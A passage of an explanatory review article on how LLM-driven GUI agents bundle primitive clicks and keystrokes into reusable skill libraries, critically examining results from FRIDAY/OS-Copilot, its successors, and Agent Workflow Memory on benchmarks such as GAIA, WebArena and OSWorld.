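# How LLM agents turn primitive GUI actions into reusable skills

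## Primitive actions, skills and skill libraries

A GUI agent is a program that operates other software through its graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons, menus and text fields that people use. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads the state of the screen and chooses what to do next, and the program turns that choice into a click or a keystroke. Earlier GUI automation tools mostly replayed fixed scripts for software testing and routine office work (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*). If the layout changed, for example because a button moved, someone had to rewrite the script. An LLM agent reads the screen again before every action, so it can cope with a moved button, and it needs no special programming access to the software.

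Each time an agent looks at the screen afresh, it needs another model call, which is another chance to choose wrongly, even if the agent has done the same thing a hundred times before. Many researchers therefore let agents save what they have worked out. The agent bundles a sequence of small actions into a named, reusable procedure, called a skill, and stores it in a skill library that it can search in later tasks. The field is very young. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) collected 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, up to the end of May 2026, and 103 of them appeared in 2026. It is still unclear whether a learned library makes an agent more reliable in software it has not used before, or only faster in software it has practised on.

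### The observe-act loop

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, write the working of a GUI agent in one line:

aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

Here g is the user's goal, oₜ is what the agent observes of the screen at step t, mₜ is what it has kept from earlier steps, and π is the model's policy for choosing the next action aₜ. The program performs the action, the screen changes, and the agent observes the new screen. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or the agent reaches its step limit.

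Some agents observe screenshots, while others read the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on the screen with their roles and names, which exists mainly for screen readers. On the web, an agent may also read the DOM, the browser's record of the page's structure. A screenshot shows what a person would see, but the model has to work out which pixels belong to a button. The accessibility tree lists the button by name, but it often omits elements or doesn't match the visible page. The text can also be very long. Bai and colleagues cite the web agent Agent-E, for which the raw DOM could reach 800,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and a typical task took 150 to 220 seconds and about 25 model calls.

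A primitive action is the smallest operation an agent can issue, such as one click, one text entry or one scroll. Before it can click, the agent must match a description like "the search box" to an element or position on the screen, a step researchers call grounding.

Take a simple request: find a desk lamp in an online shop. Suppose that the accessibility tree of the home page contains the line `[41] searchbox "Search the store"`. An agent that has only primitive actions proceeds like this:

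1. It reads the tree, picks out element 41 and issues `click [41]`. The cursor appears in the box.
2. It reads the tree again and issues `type [41] "desk lamp"`. The words appear.
3. It reads the tree a third time and issues `press Enter`. The results page loads.

An agent with a suitable skill reads the tree once and issues `search_product("desk lamp")`. Ordinary code then performs the click, the typing and the key press without calling the model again. Bai and colleagues call this action abstraction and treat it as a matter of efficiency, since an agent should not have to repeat the same planning every time a pattern recurs.

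The function removes two model calls and two observations of the screen. If a cookie banner covers the search box a second after the page loads, an agent using primitive actions will see the banner at its next step and can close it. Unless the function includes code to handle banners, it will click on the banner and its text won't reach the search box.

### Three forms of skill

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a triple S = (M, R, C). M is an instruction document that the agent can read, R is a set of supporting resources such as scripts or reference texts, and C is the set of conditions under which the agent should pick the skill. Not every system includes all three. The term is used loosely, and Li counts six different things that current papers call skills, including small add-ons to a model's weights and labels for an agent's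 role. Most skills that GUI agents store take one of three forms.

The simplest form of skill is a text instruction. For the shop, it might be: "To find a product, use the search box at the top of the page and press Enter; the category menu is incomplete." The model still issues every primitive action itself, so the instruction saves model calls only when it helps the agent avoid unnecessary actions. However, the agent keeps observing the screen throughout, and any model that can read text can use the skill.

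An executable function puts the procedure into code:

```python
def search_product(name):
    """Search the shop for a product by name.
    Precondition: the page shows a search box."""
    box = find(role="searchbox")
    click(box)
    type_text(box, name)
    press("Enter")
    wait_for(text="Search results")
```

The docstring tells the model what the function is for, and the value of `name` changes from call to call. Code can contain branches, loops and checks, and it can call other functions, so a skill for buying a product may start by calling the one for finding it. Code can also be tested by running it. In Li's comparison of systems, code skills come with unit tests or trial runs, whereas natural-language advice can only be checked indirectly, by seeing whether agents that read it do better.

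A template with slots falls between text and code. It is a recorded sequence of primitive actions with blanks in it, such as "click the search box, type {name}, press Enter". The agent fills the slot and a small interpreter replays the sequence. A template has no logic of its own, which makes it similar to old automation scripts, so designers often attach an explicit precondition that states what must be true of the screen before the skill may run. In the shop, the search box must be visible.

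Skills often combine text and code. In the SKILL.md format, a skill is a folder with an instruction file and, optionally, scripts. Zhou and colleagues list a public platform, SkillsMP, that offers more than 700,000 skills for all sorts of agents. Experiments with Agent Skill Induction, a system that turns a finished task into functions, directly compare text and code skills on websites.

### From a finished task to a library

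Most systems that learn their own skills follow the same cycle, but they vary widely in how thoroughly they carry out each step.

An agent can build a skill from a trajectory, the recorded sequence of screens and actions from one attempt at a task. Zhou and colleagues find that past agent runs are the most studied source of skills. Other skills come from human experts, documents, or the needs of the current task. Suppose the agent has found the desk lamp after a detour through the category menu.

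The model then abstracts the trajectory. It drops the detour, replaces "desk lamp" with the parameter `name`, and replaces element 41, whose number may change at the next page load, with "the element whose role is search box". Researchers call the whole process of turning one or more trajectories into a general skill skill induction. Mistakes in abstraction are easy to make and hard to notice. If "desk lamp" stays in the code, the skill won't work for a garden hose. If the model generalises too far and describes the function as also able to filter by price, later calls will fail in confusing ways.

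Verification guards against both. The system runs the new skill, ideally with a value that was not in the original task, and adds it to the library only if the result is right. Deciding whether the result is right is also a problem. Some systems have a test with a definite answer, while others rely on a language model's judgment. Li finds that admission checks matter throughout the literature.

The system then stores the skill with a name and a description, and when a new task arrives, it retrieves the skills whose descriptions seem to fit. If the library has only a dozen skills, the system can show the model all of them, but it has to search a library of thousands. Li reports that searching one flat list can get worse as the library grows. The model then chooses a skill and fills in its parameters, and the program executes it.

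Li's version of the cycle has eight stages and continues past this point to repairing broken skills, removing stale ones and controlling who may share them. Many libraries never reach these later stages. The makers of a static library finalize it before testing begins. Under online updating, the agent adds or revises skills while it works through the test tasks. This difference matters when interpreting results, because an agent that updates online may start task 50 with skills it learned on the same website in tasks 1 to 49.

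Many papers report some form of skill reuse rate, but frequent use does not always mean that a library is useful. Li points to SkillFlow-Bench, a benchmark of skill libraries in which agents called skills often but gained little from them.

### How reliable a skill has to be

A small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates that speed and reliability don't always improve together. It assumes that errors are independent and that the agent cannot correct them.

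Suppose a task takes ten decisions and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. If a skill replaces six of those decisions, the model makes only five, the remaining four plus the decision to call the skill. If the skill works with probability s, the task succeeds with probability 0.95⁵ × s, which is higher than before only if s exceeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

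So a skill that works 77% of the time leaves the agent exactly as reliable as it was, with half as many decisions to make. A perfect skill would lift the success rate from 60% to 77%. One that works 60% of the time would pull it down to 46%, and the agent would still be quicker. In general, if each decision succeeds with probability p and the skill replaces k of them, the skill has to work with probability at least pᵏ⁻¹. For the same task, with six decisions out of ten replaced:

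| Reliability of each decision | Success with primitive actions only | Break-even reliability of the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.5% |

The better the model, the better a skill must be to help it. A mediocre skill can help a weak model and harm a strong one. This agrees with Li, who lists gains from skills for weaker models among the patterns that recur in the literature. A library that helped an agent in 2024 may therefore not help a better agent now.

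A skill's reliability also depends on where it is used. `search_product` may work 98% of the time in the shop where the agent learned it and almost never in a shop that hides its search box behind an icon. The model's reliability without the skill probably drops less in the new shop, since it can look at the page and adapt. A skill library can therefore do harm most easily in unfamiliar software, meaning a website or program from which none of its skills came.

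Real agents do notice errors, which makes skills worth using at a much lower break-even point. If the agent always notices when a skill has failed, the failed call leaves the screen unchanged, and the agent then works through the six decisions one at a time, the break-even point falls from 77% to about 15%. A function that has already put the wrong lamp in the basket is worse than one that stops at the first missing button. The practical reason for preconditions and checks after a call is therefore to make skills fail visibly and harmlessly.

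Savings in time and money are easier to achieve. ActionEngine (Bai and colleagues) compiles frequent GUI patterns into executable programs, which cut cost from $0.71 to $0.06 and latency from 237.5 to 118.3 seconds. A skill at the break-even point would show equally good figures.

### Two ancestors

The idea appeared much earlier in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalized it as options. An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. They showed that standard planning and learning methods still work with a fixed set of options in place of single actions. GUI skills have closely matching parts, since a precondition corresponds to the starting set, the function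 body to the policy, and the return statement to the stopping rule. However, options are policies inside an environment, usually in numerical form, while a GUI skill is an object outside the model that a person can read and correct. Li leaves classical options out of the survey for roughly this reason.

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, brought the idea to language models. The agent plays the computer game Minecraft by writing programs. The model writes code for a goal such as making a pickaxe, runs it in the game, reads the errors and tries again. Voyager saves successful code in a library, indexed by a description, and later programs can call it. Zhou and colleagues treat Voyager as the standard example of selection, since only successful attempts become material for skills. Wang and colleagues also moved the library into a newly generated Minecraft world, where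 it helped the agent with unfamiliar tasks.

That result is encouraging, but it applies only partly to GUI agents. The new world had a different landscape but the same rules, and Voyager acted through the same programming commands in both, so it never had to find a button. The nearest equivalent for a GUI agent would be a new task in a familiar online shop. A shop with a different layout would be a harder test.

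### The benchmarks and their scores in 2026

Work on skills repeatedly uses four benchmarks, or sets of test tasks. Scores on them have risen so fast that the figures in skill papers from 2024 and 2025 no longer show what current agents can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. In older papers, the useful number is usually the difference in score between an agent with skills and the same agent without them.

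WebArena has 812 tasks on websites that the experimenters host themselves, including a shop, a forum and a map. Every task has a controlled starting state, so researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, according to Steel.dev's *WebArena* page. This makes the benchmark popular for testing skills. OpenAI's Operator scored 58.1% in January 2025. By October 2026, Steel.dev listed a score of 71.6% for a system that uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro for planning and a separately trained model for grounding.

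Mind2Web, introduced in 2023, tested whether a model could predict the next action in recorded human demonstrations on real websites. Its successor, Online-Mind2Web, has agents carry out 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The best score on it listed in Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* in August 2026 was 97.7%, based on human judgments of the outcomes. Scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the first measures next-action prediction and the second measures task completion.

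OSWorld tests agents on a real desktop with 369 tasks in software such as office programs, browsers and system settings. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results for the corrected version of the benchmark, lists a score of 43.9% for the best single model in July 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, and the best complete system, Intelligence Indeed's agent, scored 90.2%. The tracker site gentic.news lists 72.4% for humans on its *Claude Opus 4.8* page.

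In the same table, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, and only the limit changed. A skill that combines six actions into one step can therefore raise the success rate under a low limit by saving steps, without making any decision more reliable. Papers that report a skill's success rate under a low limit may be measuring speed.

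Little room for improvement remains on short desktop tasks. OSWorld 2.0 replaces them with 108 long workflows, which need about 318 tool calls each on average, against about 30 in the original. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% for that model on the subset that works offline, but this score gives partial credit for checkpoints passed. The best rate of full completion in Steel.dev's November 2026 figures is much lower, at 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, excluding a 41.7% that Anthropic obtained with modified tasks and grading. Skills ought to help most on long chains of routine operations, but the illustration above applies here too. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, finishing 32% of tasks with 318 calls each would imply that 99.6% of calls succeed, and a skill replacing six of them would have to work 98% of the time to break even.

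Unlike the other benchmarks, GAIA tests general assistants rather than GUI control as such. Its 466 questions are conceptually simple for people but require web browsing, file handling and reasoning. According to Steel.dev, 300 of the answers are secret. The questions have three levels of difficulty, and Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page describes the third as a strong jump. The top entry on the official GAIA leaderboard, from June 2026, combines four models and scores 93.36% overall and 87.76% on level 3. GAIA was also a main test for FRIDAY, the agent built on OS-Copilot, in early 2024, when no agent came close to such scores.

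## FRIDAY, the agent built on OS-Copilot

OS-Copilot is an open-source framework for building agents that work across a whole computer, including its files, terminal, web access and installed programs. In *OS-Copilot*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2024) used it to build FRIDAY, an agent for Linux and macOS. FRIDAY writes small programs as it works, saves the ones it rates highly and reuses them in later tasks. Wu and colleagues call these skills "tools" and the skill library a "tool repository". They tested FRIDAY with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

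The OS-Copilot paper reports that FRIDAY generalises strongly to unseen applications using skills from earlier tasks. If so, a skill library can help with new software as well as speed up familiar work. The paper tests the same agent with and without learning, which is the comparison needed to check this, but the software in its tests was less unfamiliar than the claim suggests.

### Planner, configurator and actor

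FRIDAY's planner first splits a request into subtasks and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph. An arrow from one subtask to another means that the second needs the result of the first, and the arrows never form a loop. In Wu and colleagues' example, subtasks 1, 2 and 3 can start at the same time, subtask 4 waits for subtask 2, and subtask 5 waits for subtasks 1 and 4. The planner also receives a list of the available tools so that it can split the request into subtasks the agent can handle.

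For each subtask, the configurator collects whatever the agent needs to know. Wu and colleagues modelled it on three kinds of human memory:

- Declarative memory holds facts, such as records of earlier trajectories, information from the internet and the version of the operating system. It also has a place for the user's preferences, but this was only a concept in 2024, because no benchmark existed for it.
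- Procedural memory holds the tool repository. Wu and colleagues started it with four tools that they made by hand, for searching the web, reading a web page, turning speech into text and answering questions about an image.
- Working memory handles the current subtask. It fetches tools and facts from the two long-term memories, passes them to the actor and writes corrected code back afterwards.

The actor carries out the subtask in two stages. An executor writes and runs a command or function call. A critic, which is another call to the language model, then looks at the system's state before and after the run. It decides whether the subtask succeeded, explains any error and can suggest changes to the rest of the plan.

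OS-Copilot gives the executor four ways to control the computer. Wu and colleagues list 24 tools that FRIDAY learned in their experiments. They also print the code for another tool, which FRIDAY wrote to switch a Mac to dark mode.

| Control method | Uses that Wu and colleagues suggest | Tools of FRIDAY that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python interpreter | Processing data, controlling programs such as Excel through Python libraries | Reading files, calculations, editing spreadsheets and slides |
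| Bash (the command line) | File operations, installing software | The dark-mode switch, a Python class that runs a terminal command |
| API calls (requests to another program or online service) | Online services, machine-learning models | The four tools made by hand |
| Mouse and keyboard | Controlling desktop programs, imitating a user | None |

The framework supports mouse and keyboard control, but none of the learned tools appears to use it, judging by their names and descriptions. The planner's instructions also include no subtask type for operating a GUI. They allow only three types: calling an online service, writing code, and answering a question from earlier results.

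### Switching a Mac to dark mode

Wu and colleagues explain the cycle with one subtask, changing the system to dark mode.

1. The configurator searches the repository for a tool whose description resembles the subtask. It measures the resemblance numerically, and no tool reaches the required threshold.
2. The model therefore writes a new tool, a Python class with the name `change_system_appearance`. The class contains one line of AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling macOS and its programs, which turns dark mode on.
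3. The executor saves the code in a file and runs it from the terminal.
4. The critic reads the code, the output and any error messages and judges whether the subtask is complete. If it is, the critic gives the tool a score from 0 to 10 for how useful it is likely to be again.
5. FRIDAY adds the tool to the repository only if the score is above 8. If the subtask failed, a component called the refiner uses the critic's comments to rewrite the code, and FRIDAY tries again. It stops after three attempts.

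The critic's instructions define the scores. A tool that scores between 1 and 4 may have the task's goal written directly into its code. One that scores between 5 and 7 works for different goals of the same kind, but falls short in areas such as security, efficiency or error handling. A score of 8 or more indicates good versatility, but a tool that scores exactly 8 still does not enter the repository.

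The dark-mode tool would do badly on this scale. Its name suggests that it can change the appearance of the system in either direction, but the AppleScript line always sets dark mode to true. If a user later asks for light mode, the search may well find this tool, and it will do the wrong thing. A more general version would take the setting as a parameter, roughly like this:

```python
def set_dark_mode(enabled):
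    value = "true" if enabled else "false"
    run_applescript(f"set dark mode to {value}")
```

This is the same mistake as leaving "desk lamp" in the code of a search function. The model made it in an example that Wu and colleagues published, even though the instructions for writing tools explicitly forbid it.

FRIDAY's verification is unlikely to catch every such mistake. The new tool runs once, on the task that prompted it, and the model then estimates from the code how general it is. FRIDAY does not try the tool with a second value, which would have exposed the problem. The model alone judges whether the first run succeeded. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to check a subtask against, and that a language model can be inaccurate when comparing two system states.

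### Practising on a new program

FRIDAY can also build tools before a user needs them. A person gives it an objective, such as mastering spreadsheets, and the model proposes practice tasks that run from easy to hard. FRIDAY works through them by trial and error and stores the tools that score well. Wu and colleagues call this self-directed learning and took the idea from Voyager, which set its own goals in Minecraft.

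A person still directs some of the practice. In OS-Copilot's tutorial, *Enhancing FRIDAY with Self-Learning for Excel Task Automation*, the user starts it with a single command that names the program (Excel), the Python library to use (openpyxl) and a sample file of invoices. openpyxl reads and writes Excel files directly, so Excel does not have to be open. After the practice, FRIDAY completes a task it had previously failed, copying a column of products to a new sheet and sorting it. The tutorial warns that the tools vary somewhat from one round of practice to the next.

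The person who starts the practice has therefore already chosen a library for the program, so FRIDAY never has to find out which one is suitable. This matters a good deal for the spreadsheet results below.

### GAIA: eight more correct answers out of 301

GAIA divides its questions into a public development set of 165 and a secret test set of 301, according to *SCOPE* (2025). FRIDAY started with four basic tools and gained nine more by working through the development set. Wu and colleagues then submitted its test set answers to the official server, along with answers from a version that had skipped the development set, for comparison.

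They state that level 1 of the test set has 93 questions. The percentages for the other levels fit 159 questions at level 2 and 49 at level 3, which brings the total for all three levels to 301.

| | Level 1 (93) | Level 2 (159) | Level 3 (49) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGPT-4 | 15.05% | 0.63% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.30% | 9.70% | 0% |
| FRIDAY without learning | 36.56% (34 questions) | 17.61% (28) | 6.12% (3) |
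| FRIDAY with learning | 40.86% (38 questions) | 20.13% (32) | 6.12% (3) |

Learning raised the number of questions FRIDAY answered correctly over the whole test set from 65 to 73, or from 21.6% to 24.3%. The gain was four questions at level 1, four at level 2 and none at level 3.

An effect this small could easily be chance. The two versions differ by 4.3 percentage points at level 1, and if the runs were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 7 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both versions answered the same questions, but Wu and colleagues report only one score per version and no error range. A real gain of a few points is plausible. They interpret the difference as a sign that agents with a fixed set of tools struggle in open environments, but eight questions cannot support a conclusion that broad.

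Most of FRIDAY's lead over earlier systems came from parts of its design other than the library. At level 1, FRIDAY scored 40.86%, against 30.30% for the previous best system, GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose for each question. The reported 35% improvement is the relative gain between these scores. FRIDAY without learning scored 36.56%, so the rest of the design accounts for 6.3 of the 10.6 percentage points. Wu and colleagues credit the planner, critic and refiner, because AutoGPT-4 also had a memory and a repository of tools and did much worse. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test FRIDAY with any of those three parts removed.

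The 30.30% is also slightly uncertain, since 28 correct answers out of 93 would give 30.11% and 29 would give 31.18%. The 9.70% that GPT-4 with plugins scored at level 2 does not match a whole number of correct answers out of 159 either. Both figures probably come from a different selection of GAIA questions.

The library made FRIDAY only slightly faster. The average time per question fell from 124 to 118 seconds at level 1 and from 239 to 221 seconds at level 2, and stayed at 234 seconds at level 3. AutoGPT-4 took 456 seconds at level 1. In the original benchmark paper, *GAIA* (2023), human annotators took 6.8 minutes on average at that level and answered 93.9% of the questions correctly.

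The small effect makes sense given what the nine tools do. One creates a folder, four read common types of file, and one runs a Python program from a file. The others calculate the length of an audio recording, the distances between neighbouring places on a list, and the check digit of an ISBN, the number that identifies a book. GPT-4 Turbo could write most of these in a few lines whenever it needed them, so storing them helped little. The ISBN tool can help only if another question involves ISBNs. Wu and colleagues do not report how often FRIDAY called any of the nine during the test, so the skill reuse rate is unknown.

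### Spreadsheets: from none to twelve out of twenty

The effect of learning was far larger on spreadsheets. SheetCopilot is a 2023 agent built for spreadsheets, and its developers wrote and checked all its operations by hand. Wu and colleagues tested FRIDAY on the 20 tasks that SheetCopilot's developers had chosen as representative of their 221-task dataset. The tasks cover formatting, managing sheets, charts, pivot tables and formulas.

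FRIDAY first set itself ten practice tasks on editing Excel files with openpyxl. Solving them produced eight tools, which can add or delete a sheet, sort by a column, format the cells of a column, count elements, build a simple pivot table and insert two kinds of chart. FRIDAY solved 60% of the test tasks with these tools and none without them. SheetCopilot scored 55% with GPT-4, 45% with Claude and 40% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each system had one attempt per task.

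FRIDAY solved twelve of the 20 tasks (60%) and SheetCopilot, a specialised agent, solved eleven (55%), so the result shows only that FRIDAY did about as well as SheetCopilot. That is still a good result for FRIDAY, because its tools came from ten practice tasks, while SheetCopilot's came from human developers.

The jump from 0% to 60% is far too large to be chance, but the choice of Python package explains it more simply than newly acquired skill does. Wu and colleagues report that FRIDAY without learning tended to choose pandas and matplotlib, and failed as a result. pandas is for analysing tables of data, and matplotlib draws charts as images. Neither is well suited to changing an existing workbook, where a task may require an editable Excel chart or need to keep the existing formatting. The openpyxl package is designed for this.

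The practice session specified which package FRIDAY should use. GPT-4 could evidently write openpyxl code, since it wrote all eight tools, so adding "use openpyxl" to the prompt might have brought most of the improvement without any practice or library. Separating the two effects would require testing FRIDAY with the hint but without the tools. Wu and colleagues tested it only with both or with neither.

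Even if the hint had a large effect, the library would still have some value, because a stored tool that calls openpyxl preserves the right choice of package for later tasks without the model having to remember it. But the library would then mostly contain one fact about which package works, which a single line of text could record.

### One PowerPoint slide

Wu and colleagues also had FRIDAY make a slide about OS-Copilot. The title had to be in the top left corner, in size 80 and a particular shade of pink. The body text needed 1.5 line spacing, all text had to be in Chalkboard font, and a 9.8 by 2.6 inch picture had to be at the bottom centre.

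Without learning, FRIDAY had trouble with the fonts, the text sizes and the placement of the picture. After some practice it had tools for text colour, text size and line spacing, and the text improved. After more practice it could also insert and resize pictures, and it completed the slide. All seven tools in the final list use python-pptx, a library that edits PowerPoint files directly, as openpyxl does with Excel files.

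This demonstration covers a single task and has no score, so it can only illustrate the process. Five of the seven tools match a step in the instructions, while the other two rotate pictures and set bold, italic or underlined text. None of the seven selects a typeface, so FRIDAY presumably wrote the code to set the Chalkboard font during the task. The stages do suggest that practice taught FRIDAY something, because its failures disappeared in the order it acquired the matching tools.

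### How unfamiliar was the software?

Excel and PowerPoint were new to FRIDAY when it began to practise, but by the time Wu and colleagues tested it, its library contained tools for both programs. The experiments show that an agent can prepare for a program it will soon have to use. Wu and colleagues did not test whether tools learned in Excel help in a program where FRIDAY has never practised.

GAIA is closer to a test of transfer, because FRIDAY learned its tools on one set of questions and used them on another. But both sets come from the same benchmark and mostly require the same general operations, such as searching the web and reading files. A CSV file has the same structure in every question, so reusing a tool that reads one doesn't test whether a skill would work on a website with an unfamiliar layout.

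A FRIDAY tool that edits an Excel file through openpyxl doesn't depend on where a button is, so a redesign of Excel's interface cannot break it. Such tools are more durable than bundled clicks, but FRIDAY has little to work with when a program has no library or scripting language. Wu and colleagues list closed-source applications among its limits, and argue that code and language alone cannot control a computer because so much commercial software is closed. On websites, FRIDAY could retrieve a page's text but could not click on anything, and web browsing was one of its weaker areas on GAIA.

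In *AgentStore*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested FRIDAY on software that requires a GUI. The work came from the same Shanghai laboratory and involved Zhiyong Wu, who led OS-Copilot. They adapted FRIDAY to OSWorld and ran it with GPT-4o. They mention no practice phase. For comparison, they list OSWorld's own GUI agent, MMAgent, which used the same model.

| Program | FRIDAY | MMAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
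| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 25.50% | 4.26% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 21.73% | 8.70% |
| GIMP (image editing) | 15.38% | 0% |
| Operating system and tasks across programs | 15.20% | 14.44% |
| VS Code (programming) | 17.39% | 30.43% |
| Chrome | 0% | 15.22% |
| VLC (video player) | 0% | 9.50% |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 0% | 6.81% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 0% | 6.67% |
| All tasks | 11.11% | 11.21% |

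The overall scores are almost identical, but they come from different programs. FRIDAY did well where it could edit a file directly and solved nothing in Chrome, VLC or Thunderbird. Jia and colleagues classify it as a command-line agent and say it cannot perform GUI operations effectively. Its zero in Impress is more surprising, since python-pptx can edit slides and FRIDAY had learned to use it in the earlier experiment. A library of slide tools might have helped there. More tools of the kind FRIDAY collected would probably have made little difference to the many Chrome and VLC tasks that require changing a setting or clicking through a page.

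### From stored tools to trained models

FRIDAY did not develop much further. According to a May 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code was last changed on 9 September 2024. That same month, the group announced a version of FRIDAY with vision, which was still under development. Some members of the group later returned to the problem of unfamiliar software, but they mostly stored what an agent learns in a model's weights instead of a library.

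AgentStore kept the idea of a library but filled it with whole agents instead of skills. Jia and colleagues assembled more than 20 agents, including FRIDAY, which specializes in the operating system. About half work through a GUI and half through code. To add an agent, a developer fills in a form with its abilities, its limits and some examples. A separate model then chooses an agent for each task. The system solved 23.85% of the OSWorld tasks, and would have solved 29.54% with a perfect choice of agent. For desktop software, people supplied the agents, so the library did not grow out of the system's experience. GUI agents and code agents complemented each other. When Jia and colleagues added only one type, the gains shrank until they added the other.

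The same month, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OS-ATLAS*, took the approach that the group has mostly followed since. They observe that research had moved from programming interfaces to the mouse and keyboard because most commercial software is closed, and they cite OS-Copilot as an example of the older approach. They first trained a model to find elements on the screen, using more than 2.3 million screenshots with over 13 million labelled elements, and then trained it on recorded tasks to predict the next action. The model has three basic actions (click, type and scroll), and users can define others, such as opening an app. This training aims to make each primitive action more reliable, not to reduce the number of actions.

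This is consistent with a limitation that Wu, Han and colleagues had already described for FRIDAY. An agent that depends on prompts can change drastically when its developers switch to another language model. They designed OS-Copilot so that researchers could later train agents in it, and they expected collecting enough trajectories to be the main obstacle.

The group tackled that obstacle in *OS-Genesis* (2024). FRIDAY started from a practice task and looked for actions that would solve it, but OS-Genesis starts with the actions. An agent first clicks around in a program and records the screen before and after each action. A language model then infers what task the action would have served. If a click opened a menu, for example, the small task is to open that menu, and a larger one might be to change the program's settings. These tasks become training data. As in self-directed learning,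 the agent explores a program to learn, but the result is a trained model instead of functions that a person can read.

The agent in *OS-Symphony* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) stores even less. Two of FRIDAY's developers, Zichen Ding and Zhoumianze Liu, worked on it, and its code appeared under the OS-Copilot name. Yang and colleagues argue that local collections of knowledge take a lot of work to maintain and adapt poorly to new software. When their agent gets stuck, for example by repeating the same actions, it opens a separate browser, searches for instructions, reads several pages and writes itself a short tutorial, which stays available for the rest of the task. With GPT-5 and a limit of 100 steps, it solved 65.84% of the OSWorld tasks, while Agent S3, a competing system, solved 62.63% with the same model and limit. It is hard to tell from these totals how much of the difference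 is due to the search, because the agent also has a new memory for long tasks.

Ding and Liu also worked on *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which again lets its agent use code. *OS-Wizard* collects training data in specialised programs such as ChimeraX, which displays molecules. The agent reads tutorials for the program and can either click or issue the program's own commands. In ChimeraX, showing a molecule's hydrogen bonds takes ten GUI actions or one command. The agent explores different routes through the program, and the system keeps only trajectories that pass its checks. Liu and colleagues used the resulting 10,919 trajectories to train an open model, Qwen3.5-27B.

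On ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, the model's success rate rose from 5.9% to 64.1%, above the human rate of 59.8%. With equal amounts of training data, a model scored 55.0% when the data included commands and 26.6% when it did not. Liu and colleagues also compared their data collection method with that of OS-Genesis, using equal amounts of data, and scored 36.5% against 13.0%.

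These gains are in software the agent had practised on, since some of its training data came from programs that ScienceBoard also uses, such as KAlgebra and GRASS GIS. On OSWorld, where the model could use only GUI actions, its score rose from 39.1% to 42.9%. This smaller gain may also come partly from practice on similar software, since nearly a third of the training samples came from general-purpose programs.

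## Agent Skill Induction: turning a finished task into functions

FRIDAY's learned tools worked mostly on files and didn't involve clicking buttons, but an agent on a website usually has to click. Two systems from one Carnegie Mellon University research group save what an agent learns while it clicks. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM, 2024) saves routines as text for the model to read, while Agent Skill Induction (ASI, 2025) saves them as Python functions for the model to call. The group ran both on the same tasks with the same model, which allows a fairly direct comparison of text and code skills.

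### Routines stored as text

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) call a stored routine a workflow, which consists of a description of the goal and a list of steps. Each step contains a one-sentence description of the page, the reasoning behind the next action, and the action itself. The instructions ask the model to look for short, recurring routines, such as searching for a product on Amazon, and to replace specific values like "dry cat food" with named placeholders.

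On WebArena, AWM updates its memory online, starting with an empty memory for each website. After every task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it judges the task successful, it writes workflows from the trajectory and adds them to the prompt for later tasks. On the map website, the success rate rose during roughly the first 40 tasks and then levelled off.

With GPT-4, AWM solved 35.5% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 23.5% for an earlier agent, BrowserGym. That is a gain of 12 percentage points, or the reported 51.1% in relative terms. BrowserGym read each page's HTML as well as its accessibility tree, while AWM read only the tree. A version of BrowserGym that read only the tree solved 15.0%, so the like-for-like gain is 20.5 points. AWM also did slightly better than SteP (33.0%), an agent with 14 workflows that human experts had written for these sites.

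Many WebArena tasks are the same template filled in with different values, so a workflow from one task can almost solve the next. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested AWM on a subset with one task per template. AWM scored 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for the BrowserGym agent that read only the accessibility tree, so the workflows evidently helped with different tasks on the same website.

The evidence on unfamiliar websites is weaker and comes from next-action predictions on Mind2Web. On kinds of website that the training examples did not cover, the baseline, MindAct, got 18.6% of steps right. AWM got 32.6% right with workflows picked at random from other kinds of site, and 35.5% when it learned from the test tasks as it went. But MindAct got only 1.0% of whole tasks right, while AWM got 0.7% with the random workflows and 1.7% when it learned from the test tasks. The workflows may not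 account for the whole gain in steps, because MindAct also uses a different prompt format, in which the model picks from multiple choices. Since randomly chosen workflows helped so much, they may have served mainly as general examples of how to use a website.

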